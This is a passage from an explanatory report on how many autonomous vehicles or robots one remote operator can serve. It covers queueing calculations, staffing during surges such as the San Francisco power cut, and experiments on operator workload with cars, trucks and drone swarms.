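The last column corrects for a flaw in the simple formula, which uses the same request rate however many machines are already waiting. A car waiting in the queue is stopped, so it makes no new requests. With only 41 cars, the queue therefore levels off, and the operator is busy about 90% of the time. The queue levels off only because, on average, five of the cars are stopped. In a large pool the correction makes little difference, since the waiting cars are a small part of the fleet.

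Putting these waits into the corrected fan-out formula also gives an estimate of how many cars one operator can serve. For 10 cars, the simple wait is 15 seconds and the formula gives 1,800 / 60 + 1 = 31, so the operator could take more cars. For 32 cars, the wait is 180 seconds and the formula gives 9, so 32 is far too many. The formula's result equals the number of cars at about 20, which is half the original fan-out. At that point, one car on average is either waiting or getting help.

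The wait depends on how much handling times vary as well as on their average. Suppose 90% of requests take 20 seconds and 10% take 270 seconds, so the average is still 45 seconds. At 80% utilisation, the mean wait rises from 180 seconds to 340 because a long request holds up everyone behind it. If every request took exactly 45 seconds, the mean wait would be 90 seconds. A company can therefore shorten its queue by giving long jobs, such as dealing with the police after a crash, to a separate team.

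Two services with similar fan-outs can also have very different waits. A delivery robot that needs 20 seconds of help every 10 minutes has a fan-out of 31, and a tractor that needs five minutes of help every two hours has a fan-out of 25. At 50% utilisation, the robot waits 20 seconds on average and the tractor waits five minutes. In dry weather that is fine for the tractor, and the farmer could probably accept a higher utilisation and a longer wait, but a robotaxi company with five-minute requests could not.

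### Sharing the work among ten operators

If ten operators share 320 machines, there are still 32 machines per operator and utilisation is still 80%, but the mean wait falls from 180 seconds to about 9. A request waits only if all ten operators are busy, and it then goes to the first one to finish.

Goodall calculated such waits for remote operation with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to decide how many people they need. It gives the chance *P* that a new request finds every operator busy. If *m* is the number of operators and *a* is the average number that the work would keep busy, then

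mean wait = *P* × handling time / (*m* − *a*).

Here *m* is 10 and *a* is 8. Erlang C gives a *P* of 41%, so the mean wait is 0.41 × 45 / 2, or about 9 seconds. (Goodall presents this formula as the wait for requests that have to queue, but it is the average over all requests, including the 59% that do not wait. Those that do wait average 22.5 seconds.)

| Machines for ten operators | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
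|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40% | 1% | 0.1 s | Almost none |
| 280 | 70% | 22% | 3 s | 0.4% |
| 320 | 80% | 41% | 9 s | 3% |
| 360 | 90% | 67% | 30 s | 18% |
| 390 | 97.5% | 91% | 164 s | 65% |

Going from 360 machines to 390 adds only 8% more work but makes the mean wait more than five times as long. A company that adds machines a few at a time may see little change for months and then suddenly have a serious queue.

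The last column is more useful than the mean, because a few long waits can do most of the harm. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which stopped robotaxis blocked traffic or emergency crews. In one, a car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. If a car in that position were among the 3% with long waits, it could block the ambulance for longer than the nine-second average suggests.

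Call centres typically aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Goodall considered this too weak for vehicles and proposed that a car should be no more likely to need help and find no operator free than a human driver is to become incapacitated at the wheel. He used the medical records of airline pilots to estimate the driver's risk at about 1 in 4.3 million per hour. For a car that asks for help once every 397 hours, the standard allows fewer than one request in 10,000 to wait. For a car that asks every half hour, it allows about one in nine million, which is hardly practical. The standard suits a car that needs an operator to stay safe, but it is probably stricter than necessary for one that has already stopped safely.

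A large pool of operators needs a much smaller proportional increase in staff to meet a strict target than a small pool does. Goodall modelled a single pool for every vehicle in the United States and found that tightening the permitted failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ per hour required only 6.3% more operators. A pool of ten operators would have to cut its fleet from 320 machines to 160 to reduce the share of requests that wait from 41% to 1%.

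In a large pool, operator workload limits the number of cars before waiting time does. If workload didn't affect performance, seventy operators could be busy 90% of the time and still keep the mean wait to about two seconds. But Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, each operator in the example can serve 28 cars, about two-thirds of the fan-out.

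Separate qualifications also reduce the advantage of a pool. If five of the ten operators can answer only one type of request and the other five only another, and the work divides evenly, the company has two pools of five, each serving 160 cars. The mean wait then rises from 9 seconds to 25. Training everyone for the most common requests could therefore shorten waits as much as hiring another operator.

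### What the reported ratios mean

Waymo had about 70 operators on duty and 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or 43 vehicles per operator. This ratio is close to the fan-out of 41 in the example only by coincidence. Waymo's operators only answer requests, and many of the cars are parked or charging at any given time, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the operators as "overseeing" the fleet.

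Waymo also reported that its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 38,000 kilometres an hour. Goodall gives average speeds of 22 km/h on San Francisco's main streets and 45 km/h for US driving as a whole. Roughly 1,740 cars would therefore be moving at an average moment at the lower speed, and 850 at the higher speed, which is between 12 and 25 moving cars per operator. Both numbers are probably higher during busy hours, and a parked car may still need someone to check its cabin.

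The number of operators on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. Goodall assumes 12-hour shifts, with four days on and four days off, so a company needs four people to keep one position filled around the clock. With that schedule, 70 operators on duty would mean a staff of about 280, or one for every 11 vehicles. Waymo's ratio can be compared with another company's only if both count operators on duty or both count all operators employed.

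Outsiders cannot calculate the real fan-out or utilisation because the companies do not publish their request rates. But Waymo's figures do set a rough upper limit on how many requests its operators can handle. Seventy operators on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles the fleet drives. If a request takes 30 seconds and operators are busy at most 70% of the time, each can answer 84 requests an hour, or about one for every four miles driven.

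The true rate may be far lower. If a car needed an answer only once every 40 miles, each operator would have about four minutes of requests an hour. The reported ratio fits both rates, so we can't tell from it whether Waymo's cars are nearly independent or its operators are very busy.

Older forecasts put the rate lower still. Goodall had no data on requests, so he used the disengagement reports that companies testing in California must file. These count how often the automated system hands over to a test driver or the driver takes over. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) also used disengagement reports. In the 2018 reports, Waymo had one disengagement every 11,154 miles and General Motors' Cruise had one every 5,205. Goodall concluded that if every US vehicle drove itself and asked for help at Waymo's rate, about 4,100 remote operators could serve them all if each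 request took one minute, or about 37,500 if each took ten.

Waymo's present staffing suggests that this estimate was far too optimistic, at least for cars that request help as often as today's. At one request every 11,154 miles, Waymo's whole fleet would send about two requests an hour, which one person could answer. Waymo has 70 operators. They have other duties, and some are there for emergencies, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. A disengagement in a test car is also a different event from a request by a driverless one. A driverless car may request help with an odd-looking bag that a test driver would deal with at a glance, without anything being reported.

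An operator can serve far fewer machines when driving them remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) models lorries that people drive remotely for the whole trip. With 0.6 operators per lorry, or one for every 1.7 lorries, the lorries completed all their trips and waited no more than 4 to 10 minutes on average. With one operator for every two lorries, the average wait was still under 20 minutes. The fan-out formula explains these low numbers, because a remotely driven lorry has almost no neglect time and its operator can switch to another one only between trips.

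### The San Francisco power cut

All the waits calculated so far apply only if cars get into difficulty independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars met the same problem at once.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their confirmation checks came in a "concentrated spike", a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. The company has not said how many requests it received, how long they waited or how many operators were on duty.

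A power cut shortens the neglect time of every car in the area. If a car that normally drives for 30 minutes without help now needs help every 3 minutes, the fan-out falls from 41 to 180 / 45 + 1 = 5. A team with operators to spare on a normal day can therefore be far too small during a power cut, even if the fleet has not grown.

Goodall's emergency scenario doesn't include this effect. He added a million vehicles to the busiest hour of each shift, as if people were fleeing a terrorist attack, but kept each vehicle's request rate at its usual level. The night shift did worse, with 57% of requests having to wait, but the average wait was still only 8 seconds. An attack that closed roads and put police officers at junctions would sharply raise the request rate.

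The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wrote *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* mostly before Waymo gave its explanation. In it he offered other explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, so that the cars could not reach anyone. The operators might have given advice that the cars' software rejected. Or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone. Waymo's account suggests overload and makes a complete loss of communications unlikely, but it does not rule out a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

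Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Blocking makes a queue of requests perform worse than the formulas predict. If five cars are standing in a line and an operator answers the last four first, none of the cars can move. By the time the front car gets its answer, the other four answers may have expired, and those cars have to request help again. Software that treats each car as a separate case will not detect that answering the front car would free all five.

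### When requests arrive together

A short surge of requests can cause long waits. Suppose 600 requests arrive evenly over ten minutes, and ten operators need 30 seconds for each. Together they can answer 20 a minute, so after ten minutes they have answered 200 and 400 are still waiting. If no more requests arrive, clearing the backlog takes another 20 minutes. The first car gets an answer at once, the last one waits 20 minutes, and the average wait is about 10 minutes.

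Ordinary requests keep arriving during a surge. If they continue at 10 a minute after the first ten minutes, they take up half the operators' capacity, so clearing the backlog takes 40 minutes instead of 20. An operator who is usually 50% busy therefore needs twice as long to recover from a surge as one who is usually idle.

Smaller groups of requests also matter on ordinary days. Daw and colleagues studied a system in which an uncertain car would simulate many possible futures and send each to a different operator, so every call for help arrived as a batch of jobs. They found the number of operators needed grows in direct proportion to batch size, but more slowly than the number of batches. In their projections, Los Angeles had 2.1 times the traffic of Minneapolis but needed only 1.8 times the operators.

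Their batches came from one car, but they suggest that a rapid burst of separate requests may have much the same effect. A rough version of their calculation shows what this would mean for a fleet. Let *b* be the average number of groups that arrive during one handling time, and *n* the number of requests in each group. The number of operators needed at any moment then has

mean = *n* × *b* and variance = *n* × (*n* + 1) × *b* / 2.

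To run short of operators only about 0.1% of the time, the company needs the mean plus about 3.1 standard deviations. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Groups per handling time | Requests in each group | Average operators needed | Operators to have on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| 1.6 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 56 |

The first two rows have the same amount of work, but the company needs 11 more operators when the requests come in tens. Doubling the size of the groups takes more staff than doubling how often they come. Daw and colleagues offer this approximation only as a guide to intuition, and it is least accurate when groups are rare. They are firmer that treating batches as a simple increase in the request rate always leads to too few staff. A company that plans from hourly totals makes this mistake, because the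 totals don't show whether 80 requests came singly or in tens.

### Keeping a surge under control

The table applies several remedies to the surge of 600 requests.

| Change | Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Further time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 20 min |
| Ten more operators arrive after 15 minutes | 400 | 12.5 min |
| Ten more operators are on duty from the start | 200 | 5 min |
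| The company parks half the fleet after 5 minutes | 250 | 12.5 min |
| Cars send half as many requests | 100 | 5 min |
| Each answer serves three cars | 0 | – |

**One answer for many vehicles.** When a signal is dark, every car that approaches the junction needs the same confirmation. An operator could give it once, and the software could pass it to all of them. If each answer served three cars, 200 answers would cover the whole surge, which is as many as ten operators can give in ten minutes. But if an operator misreads a flashing red light as a dead one, every car at that junction repeats the mistake. A shared answer should therefore cover only a fact that is the same for all the cars, such as "the signal at this junction is dark", and should expire after a few minutes. Each car must still check whether its own way is clear. The company could also ask two operators before sharing an answer,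 since two checks for 30 cars still take much less operator time than 30 separate ones.

Waymo's main remedy was **fewer confirmation checks**. It wrote that it had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Preventing requests is better than answering them faster, but it also removes a second opinion on whether the signal is really dark. A company should therefore first check its records for how often operators changed the car's decision. If they did so in 1 of 1,000 checks, dropping the checks during a power cut loses little. If they did so in 1 of 20, the cars are not ready to cross on their own, and it would be better to keep them away from the area.

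**Spare staff.** Answering all 600 requests without a backlog would take 30 operators, three times the normal number. Few companies will pay 20 extra people to be on standby for a power cut. Calling people in is cheaper, but the worst of the surge is over before they start work, as the second row of the table shows. It is better to train people already in the building, such as those who check cabins or talk to passengers, to take the simplest requests. Keeping everyday utilisation well below 70% also provides some reserve.

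**A smaller active fleet.** Taking cars off the road reduces the number that can request help. The company has to do this early, while there is still somewhere to park and the streets are clear enough to get there. Tandon and colleagues mention several robotaxis in Austin that pulled over in severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Pulling over may also create new requests for the operators. It would be sensible to stop accepting new passengers as soon as the queue of requests passes a set length, let the cars finish their trips, and move the empty ones out of the affected area first.

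Waymo also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for the police and fire services. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for plans that involve local officials and cover changed driving conditions, lost communications and overwhelmed operators. Such a plan should also set the queue size at which the company reduces its fleet, so that nobody has to choose it during a power cut with 400 cars waiting.

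### When more operators would not help

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of a system failure. From the street, this would have looked much like what happened in San Francisco. But if the cars had only needed answers from operators, ten operators taking 30 seconds per request could have handled 100 requests in five minutes.

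An operator's answer is useful only if the car can receive it and its software can act on it. If the driving software or a central service that every car depends on has failed, an available operator may be able to do little more than reassure the passengers. More operators might therefore have made no difference in Wuhan. A company can tell whether a shortage of operators kept its cars stopped by checking whether the cars that got a prompt answer drove on. If they stayed where they were, the company needs a remedy other than more operators.

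Tandon and colleagues describe a smaller case from 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. The cars stood close together in the travel lanes and could not clear the road. The researchers recommend that a failing car pull over to a safe place before it stops. To do this, it needs enough working software on board to drive without the failed part and without a connection to the company.

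If the cars cannot do this, somebody has to go and move them. Ten crews that each need 20 minutes to reach a car and drive it away would take 200 minutes to clear 100 cars, and longer if they get stuck in the traffic jam the cars have caused. Hiring more operators would not shorten that time, so a company needs to plan its recovery crews separately. It can also limit how many cars fail together, for example by installing new software on a few of them first and by not letting the whole fleet depend on a single server.

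## Experiments and field trials with one operator and several machines

The queueing formulas assume that an operator needs the same time for a request whether one car is waiting or four. Real operators may slow down, make more mistakes or forget a car when more cars are waiting, and only experiments can show which of these happens.

### Up to four cars at the same roadworks

In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people aged 18 to 28 who had never operated vehicles remotely guided simulated cars through roadworks on a three-lane road. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each car had to cover 600 metres and already had a path for the first 200. On the single monitor, participants could control one car and watch a second, while any others appeared only as entries in a list.

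Participants answered the cars' requests by choosing among paths the car offered, placing waypoints, or drawing a trajectory with the mouse. Everyone used each method with one, two, three and four cars, for a total of 30 requests per person. After each round they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The table gives the average workload on the questionnaire's 20-point scale and two measures of how far the cars strayed from the middle of a lane.

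| Average | One car | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 5.5 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| Straying, all cars added together over time | 168 | 355 | 566 | 686 |
| Straying per car over the same stretch of road | 100 | 117 | 134 | 125 |

The second row rises steeply mostly because there are more cars to add up. The third row is a fairer test of the operator's guidance, and it gets somewhat worse with a second car but does not keep worsening as more are added. Participants missed more requests as the number of cars grew, and stopped cars waited longer for attention. With four cars, participants guided the ones they reached nearly as well as before, but they didn't reach all of them in time.

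This fits the times from the German Aerospace Center's workplace, where setting points around a parked vehicle took about 50 seconds. At that pace, an operator could finish two cars in 120 seconds and start on a third.

How people answered mattered about as much as how many cars they had.

| | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 20 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
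| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Inputs per car, without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Participants also preferred the methods in this order. The last row probably explains much of the difference. Four cars need 12 inputs (one every 10 seconds) when the operator picks paths, and 40 (one every 3 seconds) when the operator draws them. Zooming out reduces the number of inputs but makes the drawing less precise. Missed requests rose fastest with drawn trajectories.

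At least one of the paths offered was always good, which gave path choice a large advantage that it would not always have on the road. The researchers therefore recommend path choice as the default and waypoints as the backup.

Eye tracking showed that participants supervising one car looked only at the main view. With two, three or four cars, they spent a little over 60% of the time looking at the main view, about 30% at the second car and only a few per cent at the list. These shares barely changed between two cars and four, so the third and fourth cars got almost no attention until the participant opened their requests. One participant asked for the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent car after a short warning.

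The study concludes that one to three simultaneous requests may be an appropriate range, and narrows this to two because satisfaction supposedly peaked there. That narrowing appears to be a mistake, because lower scores on the satisfaction scale are better. The average was −0.86 with one car and 0.47 with two, so people were less satisfied with two. The same misreading of the scale probably explains why the abstract reports lower satisfaction with path choice, which had the best score of the three methods.

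The researchers left out network delay to compare the methods alone. Delay would probably harm drawn trajectories most, since they need frequent corrections while the car is moving.

### Ten trucks and five events

Operators can also miss requests that arrive far apart. Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, tested this kind of work for the Swedish HAVOC project, a collaboration between the research institute RISE and the truck maker Scania. Fifteen Scania employees, many of whom developed automated or remotely operated vehicles, each looked after ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and deal with five events:

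- Roadworks delayed some of the trucks, but the operator did not need to act.
- A truck's sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, so the operator drove it through.
- A bathtub lay across part of the road, and a truck needed permission to cross the side line.
- A truck that had stopped at a parking bay needed the operator to drive it to a loading dock.
- A sensor failed, and the operator had to order a safe stop.

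Each session lasted about an hour and a half, so an event occurred roughly every 18 minutes. In the ROADS experiment, four cars sent four requests in two minutes. The operator with ten trucks therefore received about 1/36 as many requests per minute as the operator with four cars.

Several participants still missed alarms, although each alarm came with a sound and appeared in three places. The most prominent of the three, a red-bordered message at the top of the screen, disappeared after a few seconds. Andersson and colleagues conclude that operators should have to confirm an incoming alarm. Participants also wanted the system to rank alarms so that they would know when to stop what they were doing. The researchers add that the ranking should depend on where a truck is as well as what is wrong with it, because a minor fault at a hub entrance can block every truck behind.

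The displays lacked several things that participants needed. Participants could delay a truck to even out the flow, but could not see how this would affect deliveries. They also wanted a way to contact roadside assistance. They had a narrow view while driving remotely, and made little use of the extra camera pictures, which were on the other workstation. One participant felt that the only option was to trust the system. Participants also made little use of the map, because a slow truck could take a long time to cover a short distance inside a hub. They preferred a simple diagram of the time gaps between trucks.

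Andersson and colleagues had expected switching between watching, assisting and driving to take effort, but participants described it as a natural part of the job. But nobody timed the switches, so they may still have taken time, as they did for Lewis and colleagues' operators.

Participants thought that one person could watch ten trucks as long as nothing else was going on, but worried about several trucks failing at once. Some got bored during the hour and a half. The study did not score their performance, so it can't show whether ten trucks are too many, but it suggests that an operator with very little to do can have trouble noticing the next request.

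### Watching cars without helping them

Most experiments have operators both watch the machines and help them, which makes it hard to tell which task limits the operator. In the Coventry experiment, whose main results are in Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), people only monitored. Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. With three cars, people tended to micromanage and call for help when none was needed.

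Accounts of how well people performed with nine cars conflict. According to the paper's abstract, people could manage nine during a temporary surge without significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably". Both could be true if the drop was visible but too uneven across the 24 people to be statistically significant. It would be prudent for a company to have one person supervise nine cars only for short periods.

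Participants seem to have spent more time watching than deciding. Each car met a situation designed to prompt a call for help about once every ten minutes, so nine cars produced one every 67 seconds. Coventry University reports an average response time of 13 seconds. Even if participants spent all 13 seconds deciding, these situations would have taken up only about a fifth of their time. They spent the rest watching moving cars and judging ordinary stops, such as those at traffic lights.

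The limit of five to seven therefore applies to a team that watches, and not to a pool in which the cars request help.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest number of machines per operator in this research comes from OFFSET, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran to see whether one person could direct a swarm of small robots through a town. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

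In November 2021, their team took its robots to an army training site at Fort Campbell. The robots were small drones and wheeled vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They had to search buildings, find a target and deal with simulated enemies. Printed tags represented people, bombs and clues, and the robots' cameras could read them easily.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the site as a three-dimensional model on a table. The commander mostly gave commands to groups. If the commander pointed at a building and ordered a search, the software chose suitable robots nearby, and they planned their own routes. Much of the mission followed a plan the team had already prepared. On 16 November, the commander sent out the first wave with eight such commands. The commander deployed 74 different physical robots in 35 minutes, and 103 machines later in the shift, after 30 simulated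 ones had joined.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, breathing and posture. A microphone measured how fast, loudly and often the commander spoke, and a meter measured room noise. Every five seconds, software used the previous 30 seconds of readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and listening workload. It then combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into one score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and a score of 25 or less meant the commander had too little to do.

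The score reached the overload threshold of 60 in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%), or about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, which may be why the abstract says the commanders crossed the threshold "frequently". The score never fell to 25.

The number of robots explains these results poorly. The table compares five of the shifts, using the counts in the paper.

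| Shift | Commander | Machines available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November | First | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, noon | Second | Up to 125, partly simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon | First, sharing with the second | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

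The first commander was overloaded most often in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated machines, and hardly ever with about 90 real ones. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It happened on 17 November, while the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated machines after the mobile network had failed. At the time, the second commander was trying to issue commands that did not work.

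Both commanders said choosing robots one by one was hard work. The first felt "red lined" when the software's automatic choice could not be trusted, for instance because it might launch a real drone near the safety crew when the team wanted only simulated ones. Talking to colleagues added to the workload. The first commander also said "we were flying blind" when position data ran half a minute late.

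Only one person commanded the robots in most shifts, but many more kept them running, so a ratio of one person to 100 robots leaves out most of the people involved. Safety spotters watched the site, and others changed drone batteries and revived robots disabled by simulated enemies. The experimenter passed messages to and from the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles. That team's commander planned the mission, and its operator directly controlled the swarm.

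### How far to trust a workload score

A questionnaire like the NASA index is inexpensive and widely accepted, but people fill it in afterwards, so a company cannot use it to detect that an operator is overloaded now. Sensors can track workload during the shift, but they measure it indirectly. During the OFFSET trials, Adams and colleagues also asked the commanders to rate their workload about every ten minutes. These ratings averaged 33, while the sensor estimates averaged 47 on a similar scale.

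Stress was part of the reason. On 16 November, important visitors were watching, and the commander rated stress near the top of the scale. The software classed the *physical* workload as overload at the start of the mission, although the commander was not moving nearly enough for that. Nerves had probably raised the commander's heart and breathing rates. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it affects their estimates of mental workload less.

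A more serious gap is that no sensor measured visual workload, because the headset had no eye tracker. The team instead used an average from an earlier model of a person supervising a single drone. Searching a crowded virtual town with 100 robots in it presumably takes more visual effort. If the substitution made every score 5 points too low, and the scores follow a bell curve, about one estimate in ten should have counted as overload instead of one in 32. The noise meter also kept failing, and the team replaced most of its readings with random values around the average.

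The trials are therefore fair evidence that the commanders were not overloaded most of the time, but the 3% figure is rough. Sensor scores are probably more useful for comparing moments within a shift, such as a network failure and a quiet spell, than for deciding how many machines a person can handle.

Workload may also depend on what the operator was doing just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones flying in a group. The number of drones changed between clips, and one drone vanished from each clip. Participants reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

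When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the same number had been on screen before. When it rose slightly, their ratings were the same or lower. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. After a change of eight drones or more, the difference in ratings faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

Hunt and colleagues interpret the first result as workload left over from the harder clip. A simpler explanation is that adding or removing two drones may not be enough to move someone's answer by a whole point on the rating scale, so the ratings would lag behind changes in both directions. Either way, a company should not expect taking one car away from a struggling operator to bring immediate relief. The researchers also suggest using large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover workload.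 A large reduction might do that safely, but a large increase made people less accurate, so it would be a poor method.

### One supervisor underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban areas to find objects and report their locations. Only one person could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). The rule was meant to push teams towards robots that needed little help.

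The competition also exposed weak displays. In the early rounds, CERBERUS's supervisor had to use different computers for different robots, and the team built a better interface before the final. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes the screen for reporting objects in those early rounds. It combined the robots' measurements into one map seen from above and showed camera images, compressed and slowed down to suit the weak connection. When a robot detected a possible object, the supervisor could approve or discard the find, and could also report objects that the robots had missed. These checks resembled the confirmation requests that robotaxis send, but a robot could usually keep exploring while the supervisor decided.

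*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that another team's supervisor also had substantially more work as the fleet grew. A robot that misjudged its position at the entrance would record the wrong location for everything it found, so the team added a picture that let the supervisor check each robot's starting position. The team credits this and other small changes with drastically reducing the workload, though this is its impression and not a measurement. It had also planned a rigid process for sending information to the organisers, but learned in the field that it was sometimes better to let the supervisor step in quickly, for example by sending a robot back to a promising spot.

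A display can also help the supervisor decide what to do next. The interface in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), from NASA's team CoSTAR, borrowed ideas from computer games and included a software assistant that scheduled tasks. The assistant assigned work to the supervisor as well as to the robots, according to *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024). Even under the strict rule, Team Explorer's supervisor had help from people who could not control the robots but gave reminders about what to do.

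CSIRO Data61's supervisor could choose how much to control, from driving a robot directly to leaving it alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that the mode that worked best in the competition was "directed autonomy", in which the robots worked by themselves and the software divided the tasks among them. That agrees with the ROADS result, in which people coped best when the machine had already worked out the options.

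### Comparing the studies

| Study | Task | People | Machines | How often they needed someone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing ROADS* | Guide cars through roadworks | 23 novices | 1 to 4 | All at once, with 120 seconds to finish | More missed requests with more cars |
| Andersson and colleagues | Watch, assist and drive trucks | 15 Scania staff | 10 | Five events in about 90 minutes | Missed alarms and boredom |
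| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | Spot cars that need help | 24 drivers | 3 to 9 | About once per car every ten minutes | Best with five to seven |
| Adams and colleagues | Send groups of robots on missions | 2 developers | Up to 190, some simulated | Not counted | Overload in 3% of estimates |
| Subterranean Challenge teams | Direct a search and confirm finds | One supervisor per team | Several | Not counted | More work as the fleet grew |
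| Hunt and colleagues | Notice a missing drone | 34 online volunteers | 4 to 24 | One question per seven-second clip | Small changes barely affected accuracy |

The number of machines one person could manage varied between studies, mainly because the jobs differed. A participant with four cars had to guide each one over hundreds of metres, while a commander with 100 robots could send a dozen to a building and turn to something else.

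The operators' experience differed almost as much. The two OFFSET commanders had worked on their system for four years and used it for several hours a week, whereas the ROADS participants had only a short practice session. After a few months, newly trained operators would probably do better than the ROADS participants but worse than the OFFSET commanders. None of the studies tested operators over months of ordinary shifts.

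### Why 100 robots are not 100 cars

A company could cite OFFSET, in which one person commanded 100 robots in a chaotic mock battle, as evidence that one person can look after 100 cars on ordinary streets. The argument has some merit, because the robots worked in wind and cold with an unreliable network, and their software handled most problems without the commander.

But the commander rarely had to understand what a particular robot was facing. One order to search a building covered many robots, while 100 robotaxis stuck in different streets need 100 separate answers. Suppose each car requests help every half hour and each answer takes 45 seconds, as in the fan-out example. The 100 cars would create two and a half hours of work every hour. The commanders struggled when they had to choose robots individually, which was the closest they came to this kind of work.

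The mission could also usually continue when a few robots failed. If five out of 100 stopped, the other 95 could carry on. In high winds on 17 November, some of the older drones began falling from the sky, and the team ordered the rest of that model back. Visitors at Fort Campbell stood in designated safe areas, and a safety crew watched the site. Robotaxi failures must not hurt anyone, and five robotaxis that stop in traffic can each block a street, even if the other 95 are driving well.

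The commanders also worked without live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost their connection. Adams and colleagues also expected that even a few video feeds would increase the commander's workload. A robotaxi's operator, by contrast, has to look at the scene to answer each request.

Adams is more cautious about civilian use than the paper's opening "Yes!" suggests. In comments on delivery drones, she told Oregon State University, "I'm not saying our work is a final solution", and called it a first step towards collecting the necessary data.

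The result carries over better to machines that share a task and can safely wait. A farmer could order ten small robots to weed a field with one command, and any that got stuck could wait until the farmer had time. But if heavy rain left all ten stuck in different muddy patches, the farmer would have to solve ten separate problems, like the robotaxi operator.

### Why trouble with four requests does not rule out forty cars

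The ROADS experiment tested requests that arrive together, and a large fleet may rarely produce four at once. Its results therefore don't show that three cars is the most any operator should supervise.

Suppose one operator serves 40 cars, and each requests help once every ten hours. The operator then gets four requests an hour on average. If requests arrive independently, an average of 4 × 2/60 = 0.13 arrive in any two minutes. The chance that at least three more requests follow within two minutes of a given one is about 1 in 2,800, so the operator would face this about once in 700 hours of work.

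If the same 40 cars each requested help every half hour, the operator would receive 80 requests an hour, or an average of 2.7 every two minutes. The chance that at least three more requests would come within two minutes of any given request would then be about 50%, so the operator would face the same situation as the ROADS participants with four cars for much of the shift.

Requests that share a cause arrive together far more often than this calculation suggests. If four cars reached the same unmapped roadworks within two minutes, their operator would face almost exactly the situation in the ROADS experiment, except that participants there could not reuse one answer for several cars.

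Supervising forty cars that seldom need help can still be a poor job for one person. If the cars make four requests an hour in total and each takes 45 seconds, the operator has three minutes of work per hour. The Scania employees had more to do, keeping trucks evenly spaced and handling events, and some of them were still bored and missing alarms within an hour and a half.

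## Testing an operation before giving each operator more machines

A company has to test its own service to find out how many machines each operator can supervise, because its requests, displays and staff will differ from those in anyone else's experiment. It has to start where an operator's wrong answer cannot hurt anyone. Waymo (2025) describes a similar order for its driving software, in which engineers predict whether a version is ready before they deploy it, then check the prediction against data from the road.

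### From recordings to supervised live work

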